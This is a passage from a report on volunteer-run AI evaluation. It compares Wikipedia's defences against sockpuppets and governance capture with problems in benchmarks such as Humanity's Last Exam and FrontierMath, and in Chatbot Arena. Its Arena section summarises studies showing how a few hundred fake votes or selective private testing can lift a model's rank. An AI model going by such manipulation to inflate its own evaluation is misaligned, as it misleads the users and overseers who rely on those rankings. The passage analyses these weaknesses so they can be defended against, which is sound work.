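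Volunteers can therefore leave most of the repetition to software. Suppose a nurse in Kenya notices that a chatbot misunderstands a common Kiswahili phrase for a symptom and gives dangerous advice. The nurse writes 20 realistic questions, and an AI tool turns them into 1,000 variations and puts them to the chatbot overnight. The nurse and a colleague then each judge the same 200 randomly chosen answers without seeing the other's verdicts. At ten seconds an answer, this takes about an hour of their combined time, plus time to discuss their disagreements.

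## Saboteurs, hidden interests and captured communities

The nurse and the colleague who check the chatbot's answers have no reason to prefer one result over another, but many people who join an open project do. The most dangerous are those who hide who is paying them or who have risen high enough to decide how the rules apply, rather than the vandals whose edits Wikipedia's patrollers revert within seconds.

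### From a warning to a site ban

Wikipedia's editors usually start with the mildest response that might work. Someone who adds nonsense to an article gets a polite message, then sterner ones. If the person keeps doing it, an administrator can block the account, often for about a day at first and for longer if it happens again.

A topic ban bars an editor from one subject but lets them edit everything else. The arbitrators imposed one on an editor in the quarrel over Darwin's birthday. A site ban excludes the person entirely, whatever account they use. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reports that an arbitration case about the Maghreb ended with an indefinite ban for one editor and topic bans for two others. Even Larry Sanger, who co-founded the site, has been banned indefinitely. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site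 for ‘Canvassing’*, editors decided that he had called on followers elsewhere to influence Wikipedia's content.

Administrators can also protect a page by restricting who can edit it. On English Wikipedia, the most common form of protection requires an account that is at least four days old and has made at least ten edits. On a few bitterly contested subjects, such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, an account needs 30 days and 500 edits. These limits don't stop a determined saboteur, but they make every throwaway account take more time and work to prepare.

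Starting gently makes sense because nobody can tell from one bad edit whether its author is malicious or just new. But banning an editor doesn't repair the articles. Shlomit Aharoni Lir, a critic of Wikipedia's coverage of Israel, said that two recent bans did "not repair the content contamination they left behind." The Wikimedia Foundation has accused Lir of making unsubstantiated claims of bias, but after any ban, somebody still has to check the old edits.

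An AI project could use a similar scale. It could explain the problem to a tester who sends a careless report, and limit one who keeps doing it to one report a week. It could stop someone who turns out to work for a developer from judging that developer's models, but let them continue to judge others. The project should exclude anyone who fabricates results, and then recheck everything that person submitted.

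### The 381 accounts of Orangemoody

A banned editor can open a new account in a minute, and a company that wants a flattering article can pay someone to run several accounts. Wikimedia's terms of use require paid editors to disclose who is paying them, but many don't.

Volunteers look for sockpuppets partly by checking whether accounts behave alike, for example by making the same spelling mistakes or always supporting each other. A few trusted volunteers called checkusers can also see technical data about accounts, including IP addresses, which identify internet connections. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, because students at one university may share both a connection and an interest.

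In August 2015, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that English Wikipedia's volunteers had blocked 381 accounts after several weeks of investigation. They called the operation Orangemoody, after one of the accounts. Its operators found businesses and artists whose draft articles Wikipedia's reviewers had rejected, then offered to get the articles published for a fee. Some of the accounts wrote articles, while others made enough trivial edits to gain extra rights and then approved those articles. Some customers later got a demand for about $30 a month to protect their article from deletion. The volunteers deleted 210 articles.

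These figures include only what the investigators found. Wikipedia keeps checkuser data for about three months, so older links between accounts are harder to prove. Someone who edits rarely and uses separate connections also leaves investigators little to compare. Chatbots have probably weakened the evidence from behaviour, because one person can now write in a different style for each account.

The Orangemoody tactic that would most help a saboteur of an AI project is approving their own work. A developer's contractor could report that a model had passed a test, then confirm the result from a second account. AI projects should therefore verify the identities of people who judge reports, even if they let those who submit them stay anonymous.

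### What it costs to require accounts

Editors have repeatedly proposed that Wikipedia require everyone to register, since by some estimates as much as 97% of its vandalism comes from people without accounts. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied the effects of such a rule on 136 Wikia wikis that suddenly introduced one. They compared the weeks just before each change with the weeks just after, allowing for each wiki's existing trend.

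| Edits per week in a typical wiki | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that somebody later reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% |

The rule was very effective against bad edits, but there weren't many of them. It deterred about 242 edits a week, of which only 34 (14%) would have been reverted. The typical wiki therefore lost about six acceptable edits for each bad one it avoided. People who already had accounts also made over a third fewer acceptable edits, perhaps because newcomers' edits had given them something to respond to.

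The administrators of these wikis had asked for the rule or agreed to it, so their communities may not be typical, and the estimates cover only the immediate effect. Still, the loss is so much larger than the gain that a project with mostly honest contributors should let people contribute without an account.

The balance can be different when most submissions are bad. About 15% of the security reports that curl received in early 2026 identified real vulnerabilities. If an account requirement had the same percentage effects there, then for every 100 reports, it would deter about 65 of the 85 bad ones and five of the 15 good ones, leaving the team about 30 to read. The actual benefit would probably be smaller, because someone who mass-produces reports with AI can also use it to fill in the registration form.

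### When the administrators were the problem

Blocks, bans and checkuser data protect a community only if the people who control them are honest. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and used it to spread far-right bias and disinformation. Its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist regime ran during the Second World War, called the camp a "collection and labor camp". The administrators blocked and banned people who objected. The Community Data Science Collective's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture* reports that the administrators also ran a network of fake accounts to make their policies look popular.

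Capture happens when a small group takes over a community's rules and offices and uses them for its own ends. In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill asked why this had happened to the Croatian Wikipedia but not the Serbian one. The two editions run on the same software, their editors can understand each other, and both attract nationalists who want to rewrite the history of the same wars.

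The researchers interviewed 15 people in 2022: five Croatian editors, four Serbian editors, one person who mainly edited English Wikipedia, and five who worked across many editions. They coded the transcripts line by line, grouped the codes into themes, and compared the themes with machine translations of discussions on the two wikis. They concluded that three conditions together had made capture possible.

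The Croatian edition was a valuable target because it had many readers who cared about the national story it told. The Serbian edition was just as attractive. The Bosnian edition had far fewer readers, and one interviewee described the shared Serbo-Croatian edition as a place for "outcasts".

Newcomers to the Croatian edition also had little chance of gaining positions of authority. A founder of the Serbian edition recalled making people administrators after a month of editing and giving them the power to appoint others after two. The Croatian edition's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and for a time the administrator who took over was practically the only active person who could make appointments. People rose through friendship with a core group, which agreed in private chats on what stance to take. The group also controlled the checkusers, one of whom, according to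 an interviewee, fabricated data to clear a leading member accused of abuse.

The third condition was informal, personal rule. One editor said that the Croatian edition's administrators behaved "like medieval lords". In June 2021, the edition's page about administrators still had no procedure for removing one. The edition also had no blocking policy, and an administrator had once cited a rule against hate speech to block someone for pointing out the edition's far-right bias. The Serbian edition had written rules for blocking people and for removing administrators. It let only accounts that were at least three months old and had made enough recent edits vote on administrators, which made elections harder to rig with sockpuppets.

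Kharazian and colleagues argue that giving away power so freely protected the Serbian edition, even though nationalists could take it too, because the edition also had rules that limited what administrators could do. Its administrators were also politically mixed, so no faction could easily take over. An AI project should copy the rules but not the one-month wait, because a developer could easily pay an employee to contribute for a month.

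The evidence for these conditions is plausible but thin. It comes mainly from a comparison of two editions and from people's memories of events up to 19 years earlier. Two former administrators who had key roles in the takeover did not reply to the researchers. Much of the detail about early openness comes from the Serbian founder, who had reason to describe that period favourably. However, the other interviewees who knew both editions agreed on the general difference between them.

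The Serbian edition may also not have avoided capture as fully as it once seemed to. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that on 30 March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six of the edition's administrators and most active editors from all Wikimedia projects. Serbian magazines had accused the edition of nationalist and pro-government bias. But an experienced editor said that the six had mixed politics and didn't seem to be working together, which would make this case quite different from the Croatian takeover. The Foundation has not explained the bans, so it is too early to say whether the Serbian edition's rules failed.

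### How outsiders ended it

Croatian editors had little chance of removing the group themselves, because anyone who tried could lose their account. Editors began complaining around 2007, and newspapers began covering the story in 2010. In 2013 volunteers opened a request for comment on Meta, a site for matters affecting all Wikimedia projects, but it didn't solve the problem. In November 2020, another discussion there led to the group's leader being banned from every project.

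The Foundation then commissioned a report from an anonymous outside expert. The report, published in June 2021, called the failure of the earlier discussions a "significant weakness" in how Wikimedia governs itself. In *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), a Foundation official admitted that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks. Volunteers from outside the Croatian edition were therefore essential, but readers had a captured encyclopedia for about a decade while nobody had a clear duty to intervene.

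The expert partly blamed the decision to split one language into several editions, which let people sort themselves by political views. The report recommended that the Croatian edition choose administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions and consider merging with them. *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, Bri and Bayer's review of the interview study, points out that Chinese Wikipedia had kept editors from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore together. It converted automatically between scripts and had a policy against writing from a China-centred viewpoint.

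A single edition isn't enough protection, though. In 2021 the Foundation banned seven mainland Chinese users over what it called infiltration (Hong Kong Free Press, *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation*, 2021). A Foundation official warned that outside groups might exploit people "because they are already trusted insiders". An honest person can come under pressure years after taking office, so people's interests need to be checked again after they are appointed.

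Outside intervention can also be unfair. In response to the Serbian bans, Wikipedia editor Piotr Konieczny asked what people were supposed to discuss "when the court gives us no rationale". The Foundation may need secrecy to protect whoever complained, but if it never even summarizes its reasons, editors can't tell whether it is fairer than the administrators it removes.

### Early members who stay in charge

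Most entrenched leaders are the people who arrived first, not saboteurs. The sociologist Robert Michels argued a century ago that democratic organisations tend to fall under the control of a few leaders as they grow, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. Shaw and Hill tested this on 683 wikis, nearly all of the largest 1% on Wikia in 2010, using weekly records of who did what.

As a wiki gained contributors, it became less likely to appoint new administrators. With other factors held constant, the odds of an appointment in any given week were about 14% lower when a wiki had twice as many contributors. Seattle Wiki, for example, appointed no administrators after late 2005, although its number of contributors rose steadily until 2010. In larger communities, administrators also made slightly more of the edits to pages about rules and policy, and they reverted experienced contributors slightly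 more often. In a typical wiki, these two effects each came to a fraction of an edit per week.

Konieczny's *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* had reached a more hopeful conclusion about Wikipedia. It traced how the verifiability policy developed and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. One policy on one unusually large wiki is a narrow basis for optimism. But Shaw and Hill's sample did not include Wikipedia, so both findings could be right.

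Experienced leaders may also protect quality, because they know the rules and remember old disputes. Shaw and Hill accept that a settled elite may do no harm if it represents the members' interests. Their measure of conflict is also ambiguous. They counted people as experienced after only five unreverted edits, if others had reverted no more than a quarter of their work. An administrator who reverts someone with so little experience may just be correcting a mistake.

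The slowdown in appointments is harder to excuse, because a community can keep its good leaders and still add new ones. English Wikipedia also has trouble adding new leaders. Its number of active administrators had fallen to 411 by April 2026, a record low according to Bluerasberry and colleagues. Leaders who behave badly are harder to remove when fewer people are available to replace them.

### Four questions for an AI project

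The Croatian case suggests questions to ask about any project that evaluates AI. The safeguards in the table are this report's proposals, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Question | Warning sign | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from a false result? | A result can affect sales, investment or regulation, and nobody has listed who would benefit | Publish everyone's interests, and have a second team repeat important tests |
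| Who can become an adjudicator? | The founders appoint people they know | Set public criteria and fixed terms, and hide submitters' names from adjudicators |
| Which rules bind those in charge? | They can reject reports or exclude people without giving reasons | Write down the permitted grounds, log every decision, and let members remove leaders |
| Who can appeal outside? | The people who made a decision also hear complaints about it | Name an outside body that can reopen cases and must explain its rulings |

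The 2024 red teaming event at DEF CON does fairly well on the third question because it had published criteria for judging reports. It does worse on the first and last, since some reviewers worked for the model's developer and the ombudspeople were not an outside body for appeals. These weaknesses hardly matter for a two-day event, but they would matter a great deal if a company could use the results to prove to a regulator that its model was safe.

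The AI Incident Database also has written rules, but it relies on one editor and is looking for sponsors, which makes it easier to influence. There is no evidence that this has distorted its entries, but the database should recruit more editors and decide who hears complaints before companies have more reason to influence it.

### Evaluators who need the developer

A developer can influence a project's results without taking it over. Evaluators may want a job at the company, a grant from it, or access to its next model. They can soften a conclusion or delay a damaging report without lying, and may not notice they are doing it.

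Funding caused a dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built it with OpenAI's money, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only around December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI later said it should have insisted on being able to tell its contributors. The secrecy prevented the mathematicians from deciding whether to work on those terms, though it didn't make the score wrong.

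Developers can bias a whole field through their choice of who keeps access, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer gives access to ten evaluators, five of whom tend to write mild reports and five harsh ones. Each year it renews access for 90% of the mild group and 50% of the harsh group. After three renewals, about 85% of the remaining evaluators would be mild, even though none had changed their findings. The employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised some evaluators in September could make their work much better, but they would also lose more if it were withdrawn.

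Jobs are harder to deal with, because developers should want to hire people who are good at finding their models' faults. A project that excluded everyone with a connection to a developer would lose many of its best adjudicators. It could instead ask them to disclose recent jobs, grants and job applications, and bar them from ruling on the companies involved. Many people won't want to announce that they are looking for work, so the project could let them tell one trusted person and withdraw from the case.

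Evaluators can also benefit from results that are too harsh. A company that sells AI testing gets more customers when models look dangerous, a charity may raise more money, and a rival developer's employee may benefit from the bad publicity. The same disclosure rules should apply to these evaluators.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. A better solution for access is a contract that guarantees it for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator finds, and includes the right to publish after a short delay for dangerous details. A body independent of the developer should decide whether to renew the contract. The developer should still be able to suspend an evaluator who leaks its secrets, but should have to justify the suspension to that body within a few days.

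## Open benchmarks and public voting on models

Volunteers can write benchmark questions, or vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, without a contract or a developer's permission. This makes these the easiest kinds of AI evaluation to join, but the organisers decide which questions and votes count. Outsiders have found serious problems with how the organisers of two of the best-known projects, Humanity's Last Exam and Chatbot Arena, made those decisions.

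### Reviewing questions and code

BIG-bench, released in 2022, worked much like Wikipedia. People submitted tasks on GitHub, where organisers and other contributors reviewed them in public. Reviewers considered, among other things, whether the answers were correct and whether a model could pass by memorising text from the internet. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022) describes 204 tasks by 450 authors at 132 institutions, on subjects from chess to guessing films from emoji. Contributors received no prizes, but those with accepted tasks became co-authors of the paper.

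In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked questions from fifteen popular benchmarks, including parts of BIG-bench, and found ambiguous questions and wrong answers that earlier checks had missed.

EleutherAI, a research group that began as a community of online volunteers, collects code instead of questions. Its evaluation harness is a free program that runs many existing benchmarks on any model, and outsiders can add more. Code is easier to review than a chemistry question because the reviewer can run it, but small choices in the code can change a model's score substantially. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, investigated why one of Meta's LLaMA models scored 48.8% on a multiple-choice test with the harness and 63.6% with the test's original code. The original code compared how likely the model was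 to answer A, B, C or D, while the harness compared the full text of the answers. Neither method was unreasonable, but anyone who compared a score from one program with a score from the other would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The UK AI Security Institute set up a similar collection, Inspect Evals, with two nonprofits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Contributors write code that runs a published benchmark, and the maintainers review it and ask for a comparison with the original results. The comparison should catch a discrepancy like LLaMA's, but it won't catch a wrong answer in the benchmark itself, because a faithful copy includes the same mistake.

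### Why a hard exam attracts wrong answers

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, paid people to write questions for the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, they offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and in January 2026 *Nature* published the benchmark as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, with a consortium of contributors among its authors.

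Each question first went to several leading AI models, and software rejected it if the models did too well. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested improvements, and organisers and experts chose the final set in a second round of review.

The first step selects for difficult questions, but also for questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers one of these correctly will appear to fail. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong answers and that nearly all of these stumped the models. About 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27%, would then have wrong answers.

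The human reviewers therefore had to catch many errors in little time. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not require reviewers to verify an author's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes. One pass through 13,000 questions takes about 1,080 hours at five minutes each and 6,500 hours at half an hour each. The limit was understandable, but an expert would probably need more than five minutes to check one of the hardest questions in the world.

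### What the checks found

The organisers released the questions in January 2025 and paid people to report errors until 21 March. They removed questions that people had correctly flagged or that were easy to answer with a web search, and replaced some of them from a reserve pool, which left 2,500 questions. Later checks still found many problems.

| Who checked | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
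| The organisers | The public set | Experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of answers |
| FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory | Biology and chemistry questions without images | Published evidence contradicted about 29% of answers |
| The organisers, after FutureHouse's criticism | Biology, chemistry and health questions | Experts disagreed with about 18% of answers |

These figures measure different things, so they don't have to agree. An expert who disagrees with an answer may be mistaken, and a published paper may be too. But even the lowest figure is large for a test whose results developers report to a tenth of a percentage point.

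One of FutureHouse's example questions was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Scientists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a second, and it may not be a gas. A question like this stumps models because it is a trick, and a user can learn almost nothing from it about whether a model knows chemistry.

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in the benchmark with the help of experts and AI models. Only 668 passed the first stage. The researchers repaired more than 1,100 others and marked the remaining 690 or so as uncertain. The defects they list include missing information, ambiguous wording and formatting errors that change the meaning, as well as wrong answers, so the 73% of questions that didn't pass can't all be counted as having wrong official answers.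 Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark, so the errors had made them look less capable than they were.

Errors also limit how high a useful score can be. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that knows everything scores about 85%. Two models near that level may differ only in how often they happen to make the same mistakes as the question writers.

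### From Humanity's Last Exam to HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety dealt with this by starting HLE-Rolling, a version that it keeps correcting with help from outside experts and the community. In the September 2026 release, it also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from its reserve. Scale Labs explains that researchers will need a replacement once models reach the highest score that the original's errors allow.

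HLE-Diamond is a smaller, refined set of 1,000 questions, 272 of them with an image, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, which now classes the original exam as a legacy benchmark. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which gives HLE-Diamond a 10% weight in the company's overall index of AI models.

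A smaller benchmark gives less precise scores. If a model gets 70% right, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 1.8 with 2,500. Losing that precision is worthwhile if the refinement removed most of the wrong answers from the answer key, because extra questions reduce only random error.

A different drawback of HLE-Rolling is that each round of corrections makes old and new scores harder to compare. Each release therefore needs a date, a list of changes and new scores for at least a few older models.

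### Leaked questions and secret ones

Public questions eventually end up in training data. Developers collect text from across the internet, and a question may appear in a dataset, a paper and many forum posts. Even a developer who wants to exclude it may miss copies, especially translations and paraphrases.

Suppose a model can answer a share *a* of the questions by its own ability and has memorised a share *q* of the benchmark. Its score will be about

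*q + (1 − q)a*

If a model could answer 40% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, and it has memorised the answers to a random 20%, it scores 52%. Nobody can tell from the score alone that memorisation added 12 points.

BIG-bench's organisers put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers could find them and exclude them from training data. This helps only if developers look for the string and everyone who copies a question includes it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and left the benchmark out of its results. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam rely partly on people's cooperation, asking them on the dataset page, *HLE*, not to share or re-upload the questions.

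Errors in a benchmark's answer key can help expose a leak. If a model repeatedly gives official answers that no competent chemist would give, it has probably seen the key. A few matches prove little, since the model and a question's author may make the same mistake independently, but dozens would be hard to explain that way.

Secrecy prevents leaks more reliably, but it also keeps the public from checking the problems for errors. FrontierMath's problems, for example, are unpublished. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the benchmark. By then, people had been quoting FrontierMath scores for about a year and a half.

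Outsiders found errors in Humanity's Last Exam within months, but most mathematicians could not examine FrontierMath because its problems were kept private. OpenAI, however, could see most of them. Publishing the problems would not have exposed every mistake, because few people can check research-level mathematics and AI reviewers had only recently become good at it.

Secret tests now strongly influence how people compare models. Four of the nine benchmarks in Artificial Analysis's index use private data and together make up half of its weight, so readers have to trust whoever holds the questions.

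A project can publish some of its questions and keep others private. Humanity's Last Exam kept a private set of questions similar to its public ones, to detect any model that did much better on the public set. This is a sensible design, but Scale Labs doesn't report scores on the private set, so the public can't make the comparison.

Google DeepMind took another approach with *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark of 544 simple prompts launched in November 2026. It published about a fifth of the prompts and kept the rest secret. If the public part is representative, outsiders can use it to estimate the quality of the whole. For example, if they found faults in 10 of about 110 public prompts, the share of faulty prompts in the full benchmark would probably be between 5% and 16%. The range should be somewhat wider in practice because the prompts come in families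 of four similar prompts.

Volunteers are much better suited to checking this exam than the harder ones. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and anybody can verify the answer in seconds. Even so, the five best models, which answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, got all four prompts in a family right only 85.8% of the time on average.

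*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the launch included a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. Like Humanity's Last Exam, the contest selects for model failures, so it will also attract faulty answers, but reviewers should find them easier to spot than in the earlier exam. The larger concern is that Google writes the exam, keeps most of it secret and competes with the other companies whose models it ranks.

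### Voting between two anonymous answers

Chatbot Arena has no answer key that could be wrong. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Leaked questions also matter less, because visitors keep asking new ones.

Students and researchers, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023. It turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank players in sports and games. If one model leads another by *R* points, its predicted chance of winning a vote is

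*1 / (1 + 10^(−R/400))*

The software computes the scores that best fit all the votes. It doesn't need voters to compare every pair of models directly. If model A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, then A should lead C by 100 and beat it 64% of the time.

A small lead on the leaderboard means very little to a user. The table shows how many votes between two models are needed for the expected result to fall just outside the 95% margin of error around a tie.

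| Lead in points | Votes the leader wins, leaving out ties | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 1,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |

Even 4,600 votes would detect a true 10-point lead only about half the time, because chance often makes the measured lead smaller than the true one. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 9,500.

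The votes record which answer people liked, which depends only partly on quality. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found that visitors' votes agreed with experts' judgments 72% to 83% of the time. Experts agreed with each other only slightly more often, so the crowd did fairly well. But visitors who can't check an answer may prefer the longer or more confident one. The operators later added a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, but it can't detect an answer that is appealing but false.

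*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, arguing that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is "to typical users on typical queries" and not how well a model performs in long tasks with serious consequences. This is right about long tasks, which a visitor can't judge from two short answers. But it undervalues the votes on other requests, such as one for a wedding toast, where a good answer mostly has to please the person who asked.

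The method also counts every vote equally, without bridging. If most visitors are programmers who write in English, the ranking will mostly reflect their preferences. Separate rankings by language and subject can reduce this problem if enough people vote in each.

### How few votes can move a model

Many models have nearly the same score, so a few votes can change their order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings* (2025) found that removing two specific votes out of 57,477 was enough to change which model came first. This shows that the top two models were practically tied, though removing two random votes would not necessarily change their order.

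Cheaters can also add votes. Suppose a model has won half of its 3,000 votes. One hundred fake wins would raise its share to 51.6% and its score by about 11 points. That may lift it past several competitors in a crowded part of the ranking.

Two studies from 2025 tested this more thoroughly. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* ran simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes and found that hundreds of dishonest votes could noticeably improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimated that it would take roughly a thousand. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, because a cheater could usually tell which model had written an answer. Some of the site's operators helped write the second study and added defenses.

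The defenses make cheating harder but not impossible. The site can limit how many votes one person casts, require a login or a test that is hard for bots, and look for accounts whose votes differ too much from everyone else's. But a login may drive away honest visitors, as account requirements did on the Wikia wikis, and a filter for unusual votes may remove the votes of a specialist who noticed an error that most people missed. The operators could have a person review suspicious votes and publish how many they remove, so that outsiders can judge whether the filter is too strict.

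### Private tests and unequal data

Developers can sometimes influence a ranking within the rules, without fake votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million votes on 243 models and found that Chatbot Arena had let some companies test many unreleased versions of a model at once and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Academic laboratories tested none during the same period, apparently because they hadn't been told they could.

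Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if the models are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could explain the gap. With that margin, the highest score among 27 identical versions would be about 21 points too high on average.

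The effect of this kind of luck fades as a released model collects new votes, provided the old ones no longer count, but real differences between versions remain. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The researchers' simulations suggest even larger gains, but the reported figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. The experiments with real models are better evidence, although they involved only two pairs.

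The voters' questions are also valuable as training data, and some companies received far more of them than others. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data, partly because the site showed their models more often. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of votes, compared with at most 3.3% for the startup Reka. The site had also stopped showing 205 models, most of them open, without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had only 47.

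Singh and colleagues tested whether the data helped by training versions of a small model on different amounts of it. When Chatbot Arena data rose from none to 70% of the training mixture, the model's win rate on a test that closely resembles the site rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A company with more of this data could therefore climb the ranking without making its model much better at anything else.

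Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the favoured companies and had submitted its own models. They disclosed this, and much of their evidence comes from public records that others can check.

The operators rejected the main accusations. They replied that any developer was welcome to submit more models, that they published scores only for models the public could use, and that picking the version people like best is ordinary product development. They also objected that the study understated the share of data from open models, which they put at 40.9%. The disagreement over this share is mostly about definitions, since the study's figures of 29.7% for models with public weights and 8.9% for fully open models add up to 38.6%.

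The argument about product development is sound when a company releases the version it tested. But in April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place ranking for a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation and did not release. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The operators said that Meta should have been clearer, and they changed their rules.

The invitation to submit more models is less convincing, because a developer can't use an option it has never heard of. The remedies that Singh and colleagues propose would take little effort. The site would publish every score, including those from private tests, and announce a limit on private versions, such as three at a time per developer. It would also retire open and closed models at the same rate and show models with the most uncertain scores more often. The operators agreed that they could improve how they choose which models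 to show, but they refused to publish scores for unreleased models. Delaying publication until the related model comes out would address most of their concern.

### From student project to company

Chatbot Arena became a company in 2025, but its visitors still vote without pay. Investors put in $100 million in May 2025, and by September the company, then called LMArena, was selling evaluations to developers and other businesses. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and soon afterwards it shortened its name to Arena.

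The money helps the company give millions of people free access to expensive models and fight organised cheating, which a student project could hardly afford to do. But some of the company's customers are the developers it ranks, and its investors will expect a return. It faces the same sources of pressure as other evaluators who depend on developers, but it also relies on unpaid voters, who have no say in how it responds.

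Voters remain independent, since nobody tells them what to ask or which answer to prefer, and most have no reason to care which model wins. But the company chooses which models they see, which votes it discards and who gets the data, so a ranking based on a million honest votes can still be biased if one developer was allowed to enter 27 times.

Williams compares the AI industry's use of shared knowledge to the enclosure movement, in which English landowners turned common land into private property. The comparison only partly fits Arena. The villagers lost access to the land, while anyone can still use Arena's site and read the ranking. But Arena's volunteers have lost any prospect of controlling something they helped build. They could copy only the votes that the company publishes, and a rival site would start without visitors or models, whereas Wikipedia's editors could copy the encyclopedia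 and continue it elsewhere if the Wikimedia Foundation betrayed them.

The safeguards against capture apply here too. Arena could put people from outside the industry in charge of its ranking rules, disclose how much each ranked developer pays it, and publish enough votes for others to recalculate the scores. It would need to be careful about publishing conversations, because they may contain private details and companies would train on them. Even a record of which model won each vote, without the text, would let outsiders check the arithmetic and look for unequal treatment.

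### Scores that anyone can post

Hugging Face has tried a more decentralised design. It tested thousands of open models with EleutherAI's harness for its own leaderboard, which it closed in 2025. In February 2026 it introduced community evaluations. The maintainers of a benchmark write a file with instructions for running it, and each model's page stores that model's scores. Anyone can propose a score for any model, with a link to the evidence. The site displays the score immediately, labelled as a community result, and collects the scores on the benchmark's page.

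This resembles Wikipedia's practice of publishing first and checking afterwards, with a public history of changes. A score that somebody has reproduced by following the benchmark's published instructions can carry a separate mark.

Checking a score takes more work than reading a source, though, because someone has to rerun the model with the same instructions and settings, which uses computing time. The 15-point gap in LLaMA's results came from one difference in the code. Two honest people can therefore post different scores for the same model, and the site will look contradictory until somebody explains why. Posting both scores is still better than publishing a single official number, because readers can see the disagreement.

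The main weakness is that a model's owner can close a proposed score and hide it from the page. Owners need a way to remove spam, but this also lets them hide embarrassing results. The proposal remains in the page's history, where few readers will look. Hugging Face could instead let owners attach a reply to a score and leave removal to the benchmark's maintainers, who have less to lose from a bad result.

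Volunteers choose which scores to post. A fan of a model may run a test five times and report only the best result, which is Meta's strategy on a smaller scale. Asking contributors for the number of runs and every score would discourage this, and anyone who still left some out would have to lie.

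## What volunteers cannot supply for themselves

Volunteers write Wikipedia and enforce most of its rules, but a charity with hundreds of employees keeps the site online and defends it in court. A volunteer project to evaluate and oversee AI would need similar support. Unlike Wikipedia's editors, its volunteers would also need access to models and records that belong to the companies they are checking.

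### Who pays for Wikipedia

An opinion piece in The Signpost in July 2026 put the Wikimedia Foundation's annual budget at $208 million, including $114 million for salaries. The Foundation had more than 700 staff and contractors at the end of 2023. In September 2026, 213 of its American employees were eligible to vote on forming a union. Wiki Workers United (2026) reported that the vote was 158 to 14 in favor.

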